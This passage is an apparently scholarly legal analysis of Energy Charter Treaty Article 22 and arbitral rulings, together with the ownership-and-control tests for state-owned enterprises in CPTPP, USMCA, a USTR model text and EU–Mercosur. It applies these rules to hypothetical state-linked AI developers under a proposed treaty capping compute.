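Nykomb's lawyers called Article 22 "a special attribution norm", and Wälde defended that reading. He takes "ensure" in Article 22(1) to mean "guarantee", in contrast to the softer "encourage or require" in Article 22(2), so that the state is strictly liable, as if it had acted itself. Article 22(1) also refers to Part III, as does Article 26(1), which lets investors take states to arbitration over breaches of that part. Wälde infers from this that Article 22(1) creates no new duty and only confirms whose conduct can breach Part III. He argues that the drafters did not want governments to escape the consequences of their "dirty business" by handing it to state companies.

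Amkhan replies that Article 22(1) is an obligation in its own right. His strongest evidence is Article 32, which let listed countries suspend full compliance with certain provisions, including Articles 22(1) and 22(3), during a transitional period. A rule that only says whose acts count as the state's would not need such a suspension, because it gives a government nothing to comply with. *Second Opinion of Adnan Amkhan* gives no weight to the fact that both clauses mention Part III, since one limits a tribunal's jurisdiction and the other sets the scope of a state's duty.

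Article 23 also supports his argument. It states that each member is "fully responsible" for observing the treaty before it addresses regional and local governments. Article 22 does not mention responsibility, although the drafters evidently knew how to include it.

Costantino Grasso, one of two contributors on Article 22 in the *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*, takes another view. He calls the article "a fundamental rule of attribution" but later writes that it "reiterates" the general rules of state responsibility. The later description is fair for 22(3), which has the same subject as Article 5 of the ILC Articles, but not for 22(1), which concerns sales by state enterprises. Under custom, an ordinary sale by a state company is normally not the state's act. Amkhan adds that if 22(1) codified custom, states would answer for their enterprises only when these sold or provided something,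 which would leave other investors worse off.

Wälde's account has the same difficulty, since he says both that Article 22(1) merely clarifies and confirms custom and that it supports a more extensive responsibility. If the article attributes every sale by a state company to the state, it reverses the customary presumption that the company is separate from the state. Drafters who wanted so large a change would probably have said so.

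Another argument is that a duty to supervise is better than any rule of attribution. In 1996, Wälde and Wouters wrote that it was unresolved whether Article 22(1) was an attribution rule or a new primary duty. According to the *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*, they argued in a 1997 companion article that the treaty solves the problems of attribution by making the state responsible for regulating and supervising its enterprises. Tina Hunter, the other contributor to the commentary, agrees and argues that investors can go to arbitration without proving attribution.

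Such a duty does remove some of the claimant's work. If the breach is the government's own failure, the claimant need not show that officials controlled a particular decision or that the company was exercising public power. But it must still show that the company is a state enterprise, which is difficult when the treaty doesn't define the term, and that the company's conduct would have broken Part III if the state had acted that way. If "ensure" requires only diligence, the claimant must also show what the government failed to do. Questions about the company's status therefore still arise, but they concern the scope of the duty instead of attribution.

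This trade-off would still be worthwhile in an AI treaty, because proof that a government directed a particular training run is likely to be secret, while a company's shareholders are often listed on a public register. The benefit depends on a definition that Article 22 lacks.

### Unpaid debts

*Petrobart v. Kyrgyz Republic* shows how little a duty to ensure may achieve in practice. The facts come from the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Arbitral Award* (2005). In February 1998 Petrobart, a Gibraltar company, agreed to supply 200,000 tons of gas condensate, a light liquid fuel, to the Kyrgyz state company KGM. Petrobart made five deliveries, and KGM paid for two. In September the president ordered that a new gas company be created from KGM's assets, and the government left the old debts with KGM. Petrobart won a judgment for about US$1.5 million in December. The following February the vice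 prime minister asked the head of the court to help delay enforcement, and a few days later the court granted KGM a three-month stay. KGM was declared bankrupt in April 1999, before the stay ended.

The tribunal held the Kyrgyz Republic liable for the acts of its own officials. It found that the government had denied Petrobart fair and equitable treatment by moving assets out of KGM while leaving the debts behind, and by intervening in the court case.

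Petrobart also claimed that the government had failed to ensure KGM's compliance under Article 22(1). The tribunal accepted that KGM was a state enterprise and that the article placed "certain obligations" on the government regarding KGM's business, but it did not find a failure to ensure compliance and gave no reasons. The *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty* takes the ruling to mean that Article 22(1) is not a "sovereign guarantee" of a state company's debts. That is a sensible reading of the article, but the tribunal's finding mentions neither a guarantee nor KGM's insolvency, so the case is weak authority for that reading. The Svea Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the award in January 2007 (Charalampidou, *Petrobart Limited v Kyrgyz Republic*).

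*Amto v. Ukraine* (2008) supports the point more firmly. Amto, a Latvian company, owned most of a Ukrainian contractor that worked at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Energoatom, the state nuclear company, owed the contractor money that it could not collect. The treaty requires each state to observe obligations "it has entered into" with an investor. The tribunal held that this clause did not apply directly, because Energoatom was a separate company and had made the contracts itself. It then treated Article 22(1) as a general duty on the state to create the conditions in which its companies can comply with Part III. The state might be responsible if the way it organised or managed a company caused a breach, but it did not have to pay every time the company defaulted on a commercial debt. Amto lost on all its claims.

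In *Al-Bahloul v. Tajikistan* (2009), an Austrian investor had agreements to explore for oil and gas but never received the licences he had been promised. The tribunal found Tajikistan liable for breaking that commitment. Viñuales cites two decisions, *Amto* and *Al-Bahloul*, for reading Article 22 as a primary rule.

*Amto* is probably the best available account of what Article 22(1) requires. If an AI treaty imposed the same kind of duty, a government that had set up a sound compliance system in its state-owned laboratory could say it had done its duty, even if the laboratory then trained a model above the cap. The treaty would therefore also need a rule about results.

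### Can an investor sue on Article 22?

The choice between these readings affects who can sue. Article 26 lets investors arbitrate only alleged breaches of Part III, and Article 22 is in Part IV. Amkhan concludes that if Article 22 is a separate obligation, an investor cannot sue for its breach. Another member state can bring a claim under Article 27, which provides for diplomacy and then arbitration between governments. Unlike Article 22, Article 23 refers expressly to the treaty's dispute provisions.

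Wälde and Wouters infer from Article 22's silence on dispute settlement that the general regime should apply, because other articles, such as those on competition and transit, either have their own dispute procedures or exclude the general ones. This argument works for disputes between states but not for investor claims, because Article 26 limits investors to claims under Part III, which does not include Article 22.

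Wälde makes a better argument in his legal opinion, which is that the provisions on taxation and general exceptions, also in Part IV, would be pointless if a tribunal hearing an investor's claim had to ignore them. They would be, but a tribunal can use a provision to interpret or defeat a claim without letting an investor sue for its breach. The *Nykomb* tribunal drew much the same distinction when it allowed the investor's references to Article 22 because no separate claim was based on them. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce tribunal in *Petrobart* did rule on a separate claim, but it rejected the claim, so whether it had the power to hear it did not affect the outcome.

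The better view is that investors can invoke Article 22 but cannot bring a claim for its breach. The supervisory reading therefore frees them from proving attribution but also leaves them without a forum, which Hunter's account overlooks. NAFTA's drafters avoided this problem by naming the provision on delegated authority in their arbitration clause. An AI treaty would probably leave disputes to governments, which could bring claims under a free-standing duty without facing the same jurisdictional problem.

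### The treaty today

All of these rulings interpret the 1994 text, which fewer countries now apply. Italy left in 2016; France, Germany and Poland in 2023; the United Kingdom in April 2025; and the European Union in June 2025. The treaty protects investments made before a state's withdrawal took effect for another twenty years, so Article 22 will remain relevant to older projects in the EU until 2045. The EU's position, however, is that the treaty does not cover claims by investors from one member state against another.

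The remaining members adopted a modernised text in December 2024, and it has applied provisionally since September 2025 to those that did not opt out. The reform dealt mainly with fossil fuels, the scope of investment protection and the conduct of arbitration rather than state enterprises.

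## Who counts as state-owned: ownership and control tests

Unlike the drafters of the Energy Charter Treaty, negotiators of later trade agreements tried to define in advance which companies count as state-owned, using tests of ownership and control.

Kim (2017), in *Regulating the Visible Hands*, traces these tests through American trade agreements. The agreements with Australia and South Korea attach duties to an enterprise only when it exercises delegated governmental power. NAFTA's clause on delegated authority also required state ownership or control. The agreement with Singapore relied on ownership and influence alone. In a 2014 dispute over American duties on Indian steel, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body kept to its 2011 view of "public bodies" and held that even a 98 per cent government stake did not necessarily make a company one.

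The drafters of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) chose numerical thresholds because they wanted a test that did not depend on governmental power. The United States left the TPP in 2017, and the remaining signatories kept its text in the CPTPP with some provisions suspended. Matsushita and Lim (2019), in *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, conclude that the suspensions do not substantially affect the chapter on state-owned enterprises, so commentary on the TPP's definition also applies to the CPTPP's.

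### Four definitions

Under Article 17.1 of the CPTPP, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a commercial company is state-owned if a member government directly owns most of its share capital, controls most of its votes through ownership interests, or can appoint most of its board.

Article 22.1 of the USMCA, in the International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies*, keeps these tests, extends the ones on shares and votes to indirect ownership, and adds a test of control "through any other ownership interest, including indirect or minority ownership". Under footnote 7, ownership is indirect when a government holds its interest through one or more state enterprises. At each level of the chain, those enterprises must own the next company or control it through ownership interests. Under footnote 8, a government has control if its ownership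 interest lets it "determine or direct important matters", not counting minority shareholder protections. A dispute panel would weigh all the legal and factual circumstances case by case, including power over major spending, share issues, large borrowings and mergers.

The widest version is a model text for future negotiations and binds no state. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office (MLex, *USTR releases model negotiating texts*, 2025). USTR's *Public Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* replaces the term "state-owned enterprise" with "public enterprise" and includes any commercial company that a government "holds the power to control", whether or not the government owns shares in it. The covering note, USTR's *Building Blocks for More Resilient Trade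 Policy*, describes a shift in focus from state ownership as such to "state control more broadly".

Under USTR's footnotes to this test, control again means power over important matters, with the same exception for minority protections, but a government that can "initiate" such matters now qualifies too. Regulatory authority over a company does not amount to control, nor do loan covenants by themselves. "Government" may include a political party's organisation, or party members it assigns to work in a company, if the country is a one-party state in law or in fact.

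The trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina, has a shorter definition, set out in the Brazilian government's *State-Owned Enterprises, Enterprises Granted Exclusive or Special Privileges*. An enterprise is state-owned if a government owns or controls it, meaning that the government holds a majority of the shares or votes, or has "an equivalent degree of control" under the company's own governance rules.

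| Test | CPTPP | USMCA | US model text | EU–Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share capital | "directly owns" over 50% | "directly or indirectly" owns over 50% | As USMCA | "owns" over 50% |
| Votes | Controls over 50% "through ownership interests" | As CPTPP, but through "direct or indirect" interests | As USMCA | Controls over 50% |
| Board | Power to appoint a majority | As CPTPP | As CPTPP | No separate test |
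| Other control | None | "through any other ownership interest" | "power to control" by any means | "equivalent degree of control" under governance rules |

Every definition except EU–Mercosur's also requires the company to be "principally engaged in commercial activities", and the four invented companies below are assumed to meet this condition. No reported ruling settles how the treaties apply to companies like these, so the answers are predictions based on the treaties' wording.

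| Invented AI company | CPTPP | USMCA | US model text | EU–Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State holds 33% economic interest through a chain of majority stakes | Probably, but open to dispute | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| State holds 35%, other owners scattered | Probably not | Depends on evidence of control | Depends on evidence of control | Probably not |
| State holds 1% special share with a veto | No | Open to dispute | Open to dispute | Probably not |
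| State holds no shares but a ministry or ruling party gives direction | Only if the state can appoint most of the board | Only if the state can appoint most of the board | Yes, if it has power over important matters | Only if the company's rules give it that power |

### A laboratory at the end of an ownership chain

Suppose a government owns all of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of an industrial group, which in turn owns 55 per cent of an AI laboratory. Private investors own the rest of the group and the laboratory. The state's economic interest in the laboratory is 33 per cent (0.60 × 0.55), so the holding company's share of a $100 million dividend from the laboratory would be $33 million.

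The state keeps voting control along the chain even as its economic interest shrinks. The holding company can outvote the group's other shareholders, so it can choose the directors who decide how the group votes its 55 per cent of the laboratory. The state can therefore carry any ordinary resolution at the laboratory with a third of the economic interest. Longer chains widen the gap. With four successive stakes of 51 per cent, a government would control the last company with an economic interest of less than 7 per cent.

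The laboratory does not meet the CPTPP's share capital test because the government does not own its shares directly. It is harder to determine whether the government "controls, through ownership interests" the votes that the group casts. If it does not, even the industrial group is outside the definition, and only the holding company is clearly inside it.

A government defending itself would have some good textual arguments. When the chapter's drafters meant to include a second tier of ownership, they often said so expressly. Their definition of a government monopoly covers, in substance, one that a member state "or another government monopoly" owns or controls, and their definition of a sovereign wealth fund includes vehicles that the fund wholly owns. Their definition of a state-owned enterprise, however, mentions only the member state.

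But the word "directly" qualifies only the test on share capital, which suggests that indirect control is enough for the test on votes. Matsushita and Lim add that anyone who has voting rights can already choose whether to use them, so they argue that the word "control" would be superfluous unless it included control in fact. They also cite the long lists of enterprises that some members exempted by annex, but concede that critics could attribute these lists to excess caution.

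The broader reading is the better one in this laboratory's case. An ordinary meaning of the words covers a majority owner's control over its subsidiary's votes, and under the narrow reading any government could escape the chapter by inserting a holding company. Still, the question is uncertain enough that a government could take a case to a panel in good faith.

The USMCA's footnote 7 removes most of this doubt, since the state has a majority at every level. Lawyers could still disagree about how to measure an indirect shareholding. Multiplying the percentages gives the state 33 per cent of the laboratory's capital, which fails that test. Counting the whole block held by the last company in the chain gives it 55 per cent, which passes.

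The footnote supports counting the whole block, because it requires ownership or control at each level. If the drafters had meant the percentages to be multiplied, they would not have needed that requirement, except where several chains meet in one company. Along a single chain, the product can exceed 50 per cent only if every percentage does. In any case, the laboratory meets the USMCA's test on votes, because the state controls 55 per cent of them.

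Several state entities can together hold a majority of a company even if none holds one alone. For example, a state bank might hold 20 per cent of a developer, a state telecoms company 18 per cent and a state investment company 15 per cent, for a total of 53 per cent. Under the USMCA, state enterprises can own or control a company "in combination", and USTR's model text covers control "in aggregate" through several chains. The CPTPP's definition has no rule on adding holdings together, although a panel could reasonably add the votes of companies that the same government controls.

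Matsushita and Lim cite research that describes Chinese state capitalism as a "networked hierarchy," which combines top-down control within each state-owned group with links to other state companies.

The wider model text also has a small gap. It defines indirect ownership through chains of "public enterprises", which must be principally commercial, whereas the USMCA's definition uses the broader class of state enterprises. A company that only holds shares may not sell anything to the public, and so might not be a public enterprise. The model's general control test would probably still include the laboratory, but the drafters could have avoided the question by keeping the USMCA's term.

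The EU–Mercosur definition does not mention direct or indirect ownership. The state can decide how most of the laboratory's votes are cast, so the laboratory probably qualifies. A government might reply that the neighbouring definition, of enterprises with exclusive or special privileges, expressly includes subsidiaries and this one does not.

### A 35 per cent stake among scattered owners

In the second company, the state holds 35 per cent of the shares and thousands of private investors hold the rest, none with more than 2 per cent. Small shareholders often do not vote. If holders of only 60 per cent of the shares vote, the state casts 35 of every 60 votes, or 58 per cent. It wins any ordinary vote as long as turnout stays below 70 per cent, so it may choose the whole board year after year.

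Kim thinks the CPTPP does not cover a company of this kind, and contrasts it with the United States–Singapore agreement. That agreement presumes, unless the contrary is shown, that a government has "effective influence" over a company if it holds more than 20 per cent of the votes and the largest block. A company can also qualify if the government can determine its strategic, financial or operating decisions. Matsushita and Lim disagree with Kim, arguing that the CPTPP's tests on votes and board appointments can absorb the Singapore rule despite their different design.

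Kim's argument about votes is more convincing. The CPTPP measures the share of *voting rights* that a government controls, and a shareholder who doesn't vote keeps her right to do so. Nobody exercises that right, so the government doesn't control its exercise. The word "control" still has a purpose under this narrower reading, because it covers votes that a government directs through a subsidiary or by agreement with other investors.

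The test on board appointments is a closer call. The government "holds the power to appoint" most directors if that phrase means practical ability, which is roughly how Matsushita and Lim would read it. But the other shareholders could end that ability by turning up to vote, so it is odd to describe it as a power the government holds. A panel would more likely look for a legal right, for example in the company's articles of association or a shareholders' agreement.

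Under the USMCA's fourth test, a minority stake can be enough. Whether the 35 per cent stake lets the state determine or direct important matters is a question of fact. Evidence might include attendance at past meetings, contested board elections, and who approved the company's large investments.

With 35 per cent of the votes, the state could block any resolution that needs a two-thirds majority, even if everybody voted, because the others would have only 65 per cent. That power would not count, because footnote 8 excludes ordinary protections for large minority shareholders. The state's ability to win votes when many other shareholders are absent is different, because the state can use it to pass its own proposals.

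Whether the company counts as state-owned could also change from one year to the next. If a takeover bid raised turnout to 80 per cent, the state's 35 per cent would be only 44 per cent of the votes cast, and the state might lose. Neither government would know in advance whether a panel would stop treating the company as state-owned after that meeting or would consider a longer period.

The EU–Mercosur formula is less likely to cover this company. It requires the state to exercise control equivalent to a majority under the company's governance rules, and control that results from other shareholders' apathy does not come from those rules. The result could be different if the articles gave the state extra votes or the right to name the chief executive.

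### One per cent and a veto

Matsushita and Lim note that governments often keep special shares in companies they have privatised. A government might, for example, hold 1 per cent of an AI developer through a share that lets it block a merger, a move of headquarters abroad, or any single investment above $500 million.

A company that a government controls only through a special voting share with veto rights falls outside the CPTPP's definition, unless the share also carries the power to appoint most of the board. According to Kim, the United States–Singapore agreement covered such companies. The omission from the CPTPP looks deliberate, because both countries took part in the TPP negotiations and the negotiators could have used the earlier agreement's clause.

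The outcome is much less clear under the USMCA. The special share is a minority ownership interest, so the result depends on whether a veto lets its holder "determine or direct important matters". Footnote 8 lists major investments and mergers among these matters, which are the kind of decision that special shares cover, and a government that can refuse every merger arguably determines whether the company merges.

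Yet a veto holder can't force the company to merge. Private minority investors also often bargain for vetoes over the same decisions, and footnote 8 excludes minority protections without defining them. The USMCA's drafters evidently knew about special shares, because Article 22.10 in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* requires a government to describe on request any special shares it holds in a state-owned enterprise. But they did not provide that such shares make a company state-owned.

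A panel could decide such cases by asking whether a private investor with the same stake could have obtained the same right. An investor with a fifth of a company might well get a veto over its sale, but an investor with 1 per cent usually would not. Under this test, the government's veto goes beyond minority protection. The test is sensible, but the footnote does not include it, and a panel could as easily treat all vetoes alike.

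USTR's model text doesn't settle the question. It adds the power to "initiate" important matters, which would help with a shareholder who can put proposals to the board, but a veto only blocks decisions. The text also keeps the exclusion for minority protections. Under the EU–Mercosur formula, the vetoes do arise from the company's governance rules, but three vetoes are hardly equivalent to a majority of votes.

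An AI treaty may need a different control test from trade law. Trade negotiators worry mostly about governments that push companies into uncommercial decisions, so they reasonably ask whether the state can run the business. Under a treaty that capped computing power, the ability to stop a training run would matter as much as the ability to run the company. A government that could veto a $500 million investment could prevent many forbidden runs, even though it could not order one. If negotiators copied footnote 8 into such a treaty, they might exclude that veto, the government's most relevant power, as a minority protection.

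### No shares at all

The fourth developer has only private shareholders. Officials at a ministry, or an organisation of the ruling political party, tell its managers what they expect, and the managers comply.

Ownership is not always necessary even under the CPTPP. The test on board appointments, unlike the one on votes, does not refer to ownership interests. If a statute let a minister appoint most of a private company's directors, the company would meet the test even if the state owned none of it. The USMCA has the same test. It also has a broader test of control, but that one requires an ownership interest of some kind.

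Under either agreement, directing a company without a power of appointment does not make it state-owned. Even if a party committee chose the directors in practice, that might not be enough, because the power must belong to the member state and a ruling party is not obviously the state. A complaining government would have to show that the party acted on the state's behalf, or that party and state were the same for this purpose.

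USTR wrote its footnote on political parties for this situation. Under it, the developer would be a public enterprise if the party organisation, or members it had assigned to the company, could determine, direct or initiate important matters. The presence of party officials would not be enough. A companion text, USTR's *Non-Market Policies and Practices*, lists as a practice of concern the placing of ruling-party officials in "private enterprises" to monitor or influence commercial decisions. It still treats these companies as private, which implies that officials can influence a company without controlling it.

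Direction by a ministry is harder to classify. Under the model text, regulatory authority does not amount to control, so a safety regulator that could prohibit a training run would not turn every developer into a public enterprise. The exclusion is necessary because otherwise stricter regulation would make a state answerable for more companies. But it could also protect a ministry that never issued a formal order and let managers understand that their licence depended on cooperation. The parties might then dispute whether the threat was regulation or control.

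Another gap concerns large government customers. USTR expressly addresses loan covenants, which do not confer control by themselves, but not purchasing contracts. A defence ministry that buys most of a developer's output may strongly influence what the developer builds next. By analogy with loans, the contract alone would probably not establish control, though a panel could consider it among other facts.

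The footnote on political parties would also be politically difficult to include in an AI treaty that negotiators wanted China to sign. It applies only to a one-party state "de jure or de facto", and gives no test for deciding whether a country is one in fact. USTR presented the model texts as tools for allies and partners, and the covering note repeatedly names China as the source of the problems they address. A neutral version might refer to any person or organisation through which a government exercises control, but then the complaining state would have to prove the link between party and government.

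The EU–Mercosur definition requires control to rest on the company's governance rules, so informal direction would not satisfy it. If the articles of association gave a party committee the final say on major decisions, the company might qualify. The agreement also has a separate category for enterprises with "exclusive or special privileges", which applies to private companies regardless of who controls them. A government grants such a privilege when it gives one or a few suppliers a right without objective, proportional and non-discriminatory criteria, and so substantially hampers their rivals. An AI developer could fall into this category if it received the only licence to serve public hospitals on those terms, but not merely by following the ministry's wishes.

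### Coverage against certainty

Kim accepts that a numerical definition is easier to apply but criticises the TPP's definition for relying on proxies. It covers some companies that cause none of the problems that led to the rules and misses some that cause all of them. Because companies below the threshold are not covered, he expects governments to restructure their holdings to stay below it.

A government with 51 per cent of a developer could restructure by selling only two percentage points to private investors. With the remaining 49 per cent, it would still win every simple-majority vote unless turnout reached 98 per cent. If the government had no legal right to appoint most of the board, the developer would probably fall outside the CPTPP's definition of a state-owned enterprise, while the government's practical power stayed the same.

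The definitions can also err by covering companies that the government does not run. A government that buys 51 per cent of a failing company and leaves the managers alone owns a state-owned enterprise under all four definitions. Emlak, the Turkish company in *Tulip*, would also have met the CPTPP's test on votes, although its conduct was not attributable to Turkey under the customary tests. This error has milder consequences in a trade chapter, because meeting the definition only brings the company within the duties that the treaty places on its government.

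Indirect ownership is the extension that adds the most coverage with the least uncertainty. Including it stops governments from using a holding company to avoid the rules, and anyone can trace the chain of ownership and calculate the state's share where share registers are public. A drafter should specify whether to multiply the percentages along the chain or count the last shareholding in full. Counting it in full suits an AI treaty better, because whoever controls the votes can decide on a training run even if they receive little of the profit.

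A test that includes control through a minority stake would cover the developer with a 35 per cent state shareholder, and perhaps the one with a special share, but governments could no longer tell from a register which companies they had to supervise. That uncertainty is tolerable in a subsidy dispute, where a panel reviews past events. It is more troublesome if a government has to know before a training run starts whether the treaty makes it responsible for supervising the developer.

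Removing the ownership requirement altogether allows a treaty to cover politically supervised developers, which none of the other extensions can reliably do. It also brings back some of the difficulty of proof under Article 8 of the ILC Articles. The burden is lighter, because a complainant need only show that the government has power over the company's important decisions, not that it directed a particular training run, but evidence of that power may be just as hard to obtain.

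The presumption in the United States–Singapore agreement is a useful compromise for minority stakes. It rests on two facts that are fairly easy to check, the size of the state's shareholding and whether it is the largest, and can be rebutted with evidence that the state has no real influence. The government that holds the shares is usually better placed than a foreign rival to produce that evidence. Such a presumption would cover the 35 per cent developer without a long inquiry into attendance at shareholder meetings. It would not cover a developer in which the state has no shares. In that case, a drafter would have to choose between accepting the uncertainty of a control test and leaving the company to the customary rules.

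## Which state-owned firms are exempt

A company can meet the ownership test in a trade agreement and still be exempt from most of the rules. The CPTPP and the USMCA exempt non-commercial bodies, small companies, certain public funds and many companies that governments listed in annexes. These exemptions suit the chapters' aim of fair competition, because a state body that competes little or not at all does little harm to foreign rivals. An AI treaty would have a different purpose, because a model can be dangerous whether or not anyone sells it.

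### Commercial activity

Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a company counts as a state-owned enterprise only if it is "principally engaged in commercial activities". An activity is commercial if the company undertakes it "with an orientation toward profit-making" and sells the good or service to consumers in quantities and at prices that the company decides. According to the first footnote in the International Trade Administration's text of the USMCA, work on a not-for-profit or cost-recovery basis does not qualify, and Global Affairs Canada gives public transport systems as an example. Under a second footnote, general price controls do not exempt a company, so a state electricity company does not stop being commercial merely because a regulator caps every supplier's prices.

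The test is whether a firm aims to make a profit. Our World Is Not for Sale's *Provisions likely to be proposed if SOEs (competition) are added*, a critical briefing by a campaign network, points out that the rules can therefore cover a company that is losing money. The two agreements are less clear about a non-profit body that happens to earn a surplus. USTR's model text settles this by providing that "incidental revenue in excess of costs" does not make a body profit-seeking.

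Neither agreement explains how to measure "principally". A state-owned AI developer might spend 90 per cent of its budget on research but earn most of its income by selling access to its models. A panel that looked at income would consider the developer mainly commercial, but one that looked at spending might not.

If an AI treaty covered only state-owned firms that seek a profit, it would exempt a state research institute that trained very large models and gave them away. A government could also exempt a developer by having it charge only enough to cover its costs. Negotiators could avoid both problems by leaving out the profit condition, but they would then need another way to exclude ordinary university departments.

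CPTPP members may change the definition of a state-owned enterprise. The *2025 Committee Reports* (2025) from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) record talks on a Canadian proposal to amend it. The UK government's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025) recommends a study of whether the text needs updating.

### The revenue threshold

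Article 17.13.5 of the CPTPP exempts a state-owned enterprise from four articles if its annual revenue from commercial activities was below a threshold "in any one of the three previous consecutive fiscal years". The threshold started at 200 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The USMCA has the same rule in Article 22.13.5, with a starting threshold of 175 million SDRs.

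One year below the threshold is therefore enough to exempt a company. A company with commercial revenue of 600 million SDRs in the first year, 190 million in the second and 900 million in the third is exempt in the fourth. It stays exempt in the fifth, because the second year is still among the previous three, and the rules apply only from the sixth. The rule is probably meant to keep companies near the threshold from moving in and out of the exemption every year.

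The four articles cover commercial conduct and discrimination (17.4), subsidies to state companies (17.6), transparency (17.10) and the chapter's committee (17.12). Articles 17.3 and 17.5 still apply to companies below the threshold. Article 17.3 covers delegated authority, and Article 17.5 requires members to let their courts hear commercial claims against companies owned by foreign governments and to ensure that regulators of state companies are impartial.

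An SDR has been worth roughly US$1.35 in recent years. At that rate, the CPTPP's starting threshold is about US$270 million and the USMCA's about US$236 million. Governments convert SDRs at their own official rates, which the CPTPP bases on a three-year average. For instance, the Government of Canada's *Contracting Policy Notice 2025-8 Trade Agreements* (2025) puts the usual 5 million SDR threshold for public construction contracts at C$9.2 million, or C$1.84 per SDR.

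Both agreements adjust the threshold for inflation every three years. The formula is:

new threshold = old threshold × (1 + w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + w₅π₅)

Here each w is a currency's weight in the SDR basket, and each π is the cumulative three-year rise in that economy's GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices. The table shows an example adjustment using the basket weights in force since 2022 and invented price rises.

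| Currency | Weight | Invented price rise over three years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 43.38% | 12% | 5.2% |
| Euro | 29.31% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Chinese renminbi | 12.28% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Japanese yen | 7.59% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Pound sterling | 7.44% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.0% |

A threshold of 221 million SDRs would rise to about 243 million, or US$328 million.

The threshold for 2022 to 2024 was 221,047,735.69 SDRs, according to the *2022 Committee Report* (2022) of the CPTPP Committee on State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies. That is 10.5 per cent above the original 200 million, although the increase may combine two adjustments, because the first was due in January 2019. The members settled the figure only after their meeting in September 2022, more than eight months into the period it covered. The committee had warned in its *Committee Report* (2021)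 that the IMF would probably publish the necessary data late. In July 2025, according to DFAT, members were still discussing how to calculate that year's threshold.

A threshold like this saves governments from monitoring hundreds of small companies whose sales hardly affect trade. But in an AI treaty it would normally exempt a new developer for at least its first three years, however fast it grew, and that is long enough to build a data centre and train several models. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk, because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

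### Public funds and government customers

The CPTPP's rules on state-owned enterprises do not apply to a sovereign wealth fund, except to stop a government from channelling subsidies through it. To qualify, the fund must exist solely to invest a state's financial assets. It must also belong to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds or endorse the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code that such funds agreed in 2008. The USMCA has no such exclusion. Both agreements exclude independent pension funds, which must owe a duty to their members and take no investment direction from the government.

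These exclusions presumably reflect the idea that a fund does not distort competition if it invests only for a return and at arm's length from ministers. The pension exclusion covers companies that the fund owns or controls, again with an exception for subsidies. The exclusion for sovereign wealth funds, by contrast, covers vehicles that hold the fund's investments but does not mention the businesses in which it invests.

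Singapore's annex supports the view that these businesses remain within the chapter. It gives special treatment to companies that the country's sovereign wealth funds own or control, and most of the annex would be unnecessary if the general exclusion covered such companies. Singapore need not ensure that they buy and sell on commercial terms, and it is generally not responsible for the subsidies they give to other state companies. The subsidy exemption ends if, in the previous five years, Singapore or the fund has appointed the chief executive, most of the other senior managers or most of the board. It also ends if either has used its legal rights to direct business decisions in a way that conflicts with the chapter, or if law or policy dictates the company's purchases or sales.

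The Singapore rule is attractive because it depends on what a government has done rather than what it owns. But it rewards a government for leaving its company alone, whereas a cap on training runs would require the government to intervene.

Neither chapter covers government purchases, which the CPTPP regulates in its procurement chapter. Under the CPTPP, nothing in Chapter 17 "shall prevent" a state-owned enterprise from supplying goods or services exclusively to its own government for governmental functions. This wording permits an exclusive arrangement but does not clearly release the company from the other rules, although METI, Japan's trade ministry, describes such supplies as outside the chapter altogether. Both agreements also exempt services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority from their main duties. That phrase comes from the World Trade Organization's services agreement,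 where it means services supplied neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers.

USTR's model goes further for goods, with a footnote that treats a company's sales as non-commercial if it sells principally to a government for that government's own use. The footnote does not mention services, so it would cover a company that sold servers to a defence ministry but not necessarily one that sold the ministry access to an AI model.

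Trade negotiators had good reason to exempt state arsenals and printing works that serve their own governments. If an AI treaty copied these exemptions, however, a developer could be exempt because it works only for the military, even though it might be the developer that other governments most want the treaty to cover.

### Annexes, provinces and transition periods

Each CPTPP member could also use Annex IV to exempt particular activities of its state-owned enterprises from the rules on commercial conduct and subsidies. Some of the companies that Brunei and Viet Nam listed are also exempt from the transparency article, according to footnotes in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018). Malaysia obtained a separate annex for two savings institutions, Permodalan Nasional Berhad and the pilgrims' fund Lembaga Tabung Haji,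 on conditions like those for pension funds.

Annex 17-D exempts companies owned by provinces, states or cities from many of the chapter's duties, to an extent that varies by country. Malaysia and Viet Nam are exempt from all the rules on commercial conduct and transparency for such companies, while Australia must still ensure that its local companies do not discriminate when they sell. The members undertook to negotiate within five years on extending the rules to these companies. The exemptions do not cover Article 17.3, so a province's company must still use any delegated governmental power consistently with the agreement.

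An exemption for firms owned by local governments would be hard to justify in an AI treaty, especially for countries whose provinces and cities invest in technology firms. It could also tempt a central government to transfer a laboratory to a province. The customary rules, by contrast, make no exception for provincial governments.

Transition periods were a way to bring in countries with large state sectors. For two years after the CPTPP took effect for Malaysia, other members could not bring disputes against it over companies that Khazanah Nasional, its sovereign wealth fund, owned or controlled, although the chapter's duties still applied. According to the relevant footnote, Malaysia was still preparing legislation to reform state companies. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, gives the date of entry into force as 29 November 2022, so the protection ended in November 2024.

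Brunei, Malaysia and Viet Nam also received a higher revenue threshold of 500 million SDRs, about US$675 million, for their first five years in the treaty, according to another footnote in the World Trade Institute's text. The higher threshold applies only to the articles on commercial conduct and subsidies. It expired for Viet Nam in January 2024, and lasts until November 2027 for Malaysia and July 2028 for Brunei.

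A country that joined an AI treaty late might fairly ask for time to set up an inspectorate or a register of developers. Delaying the computing cap would be riskier, because a company that trained a forbidden model during the transition would still have it afterwards.
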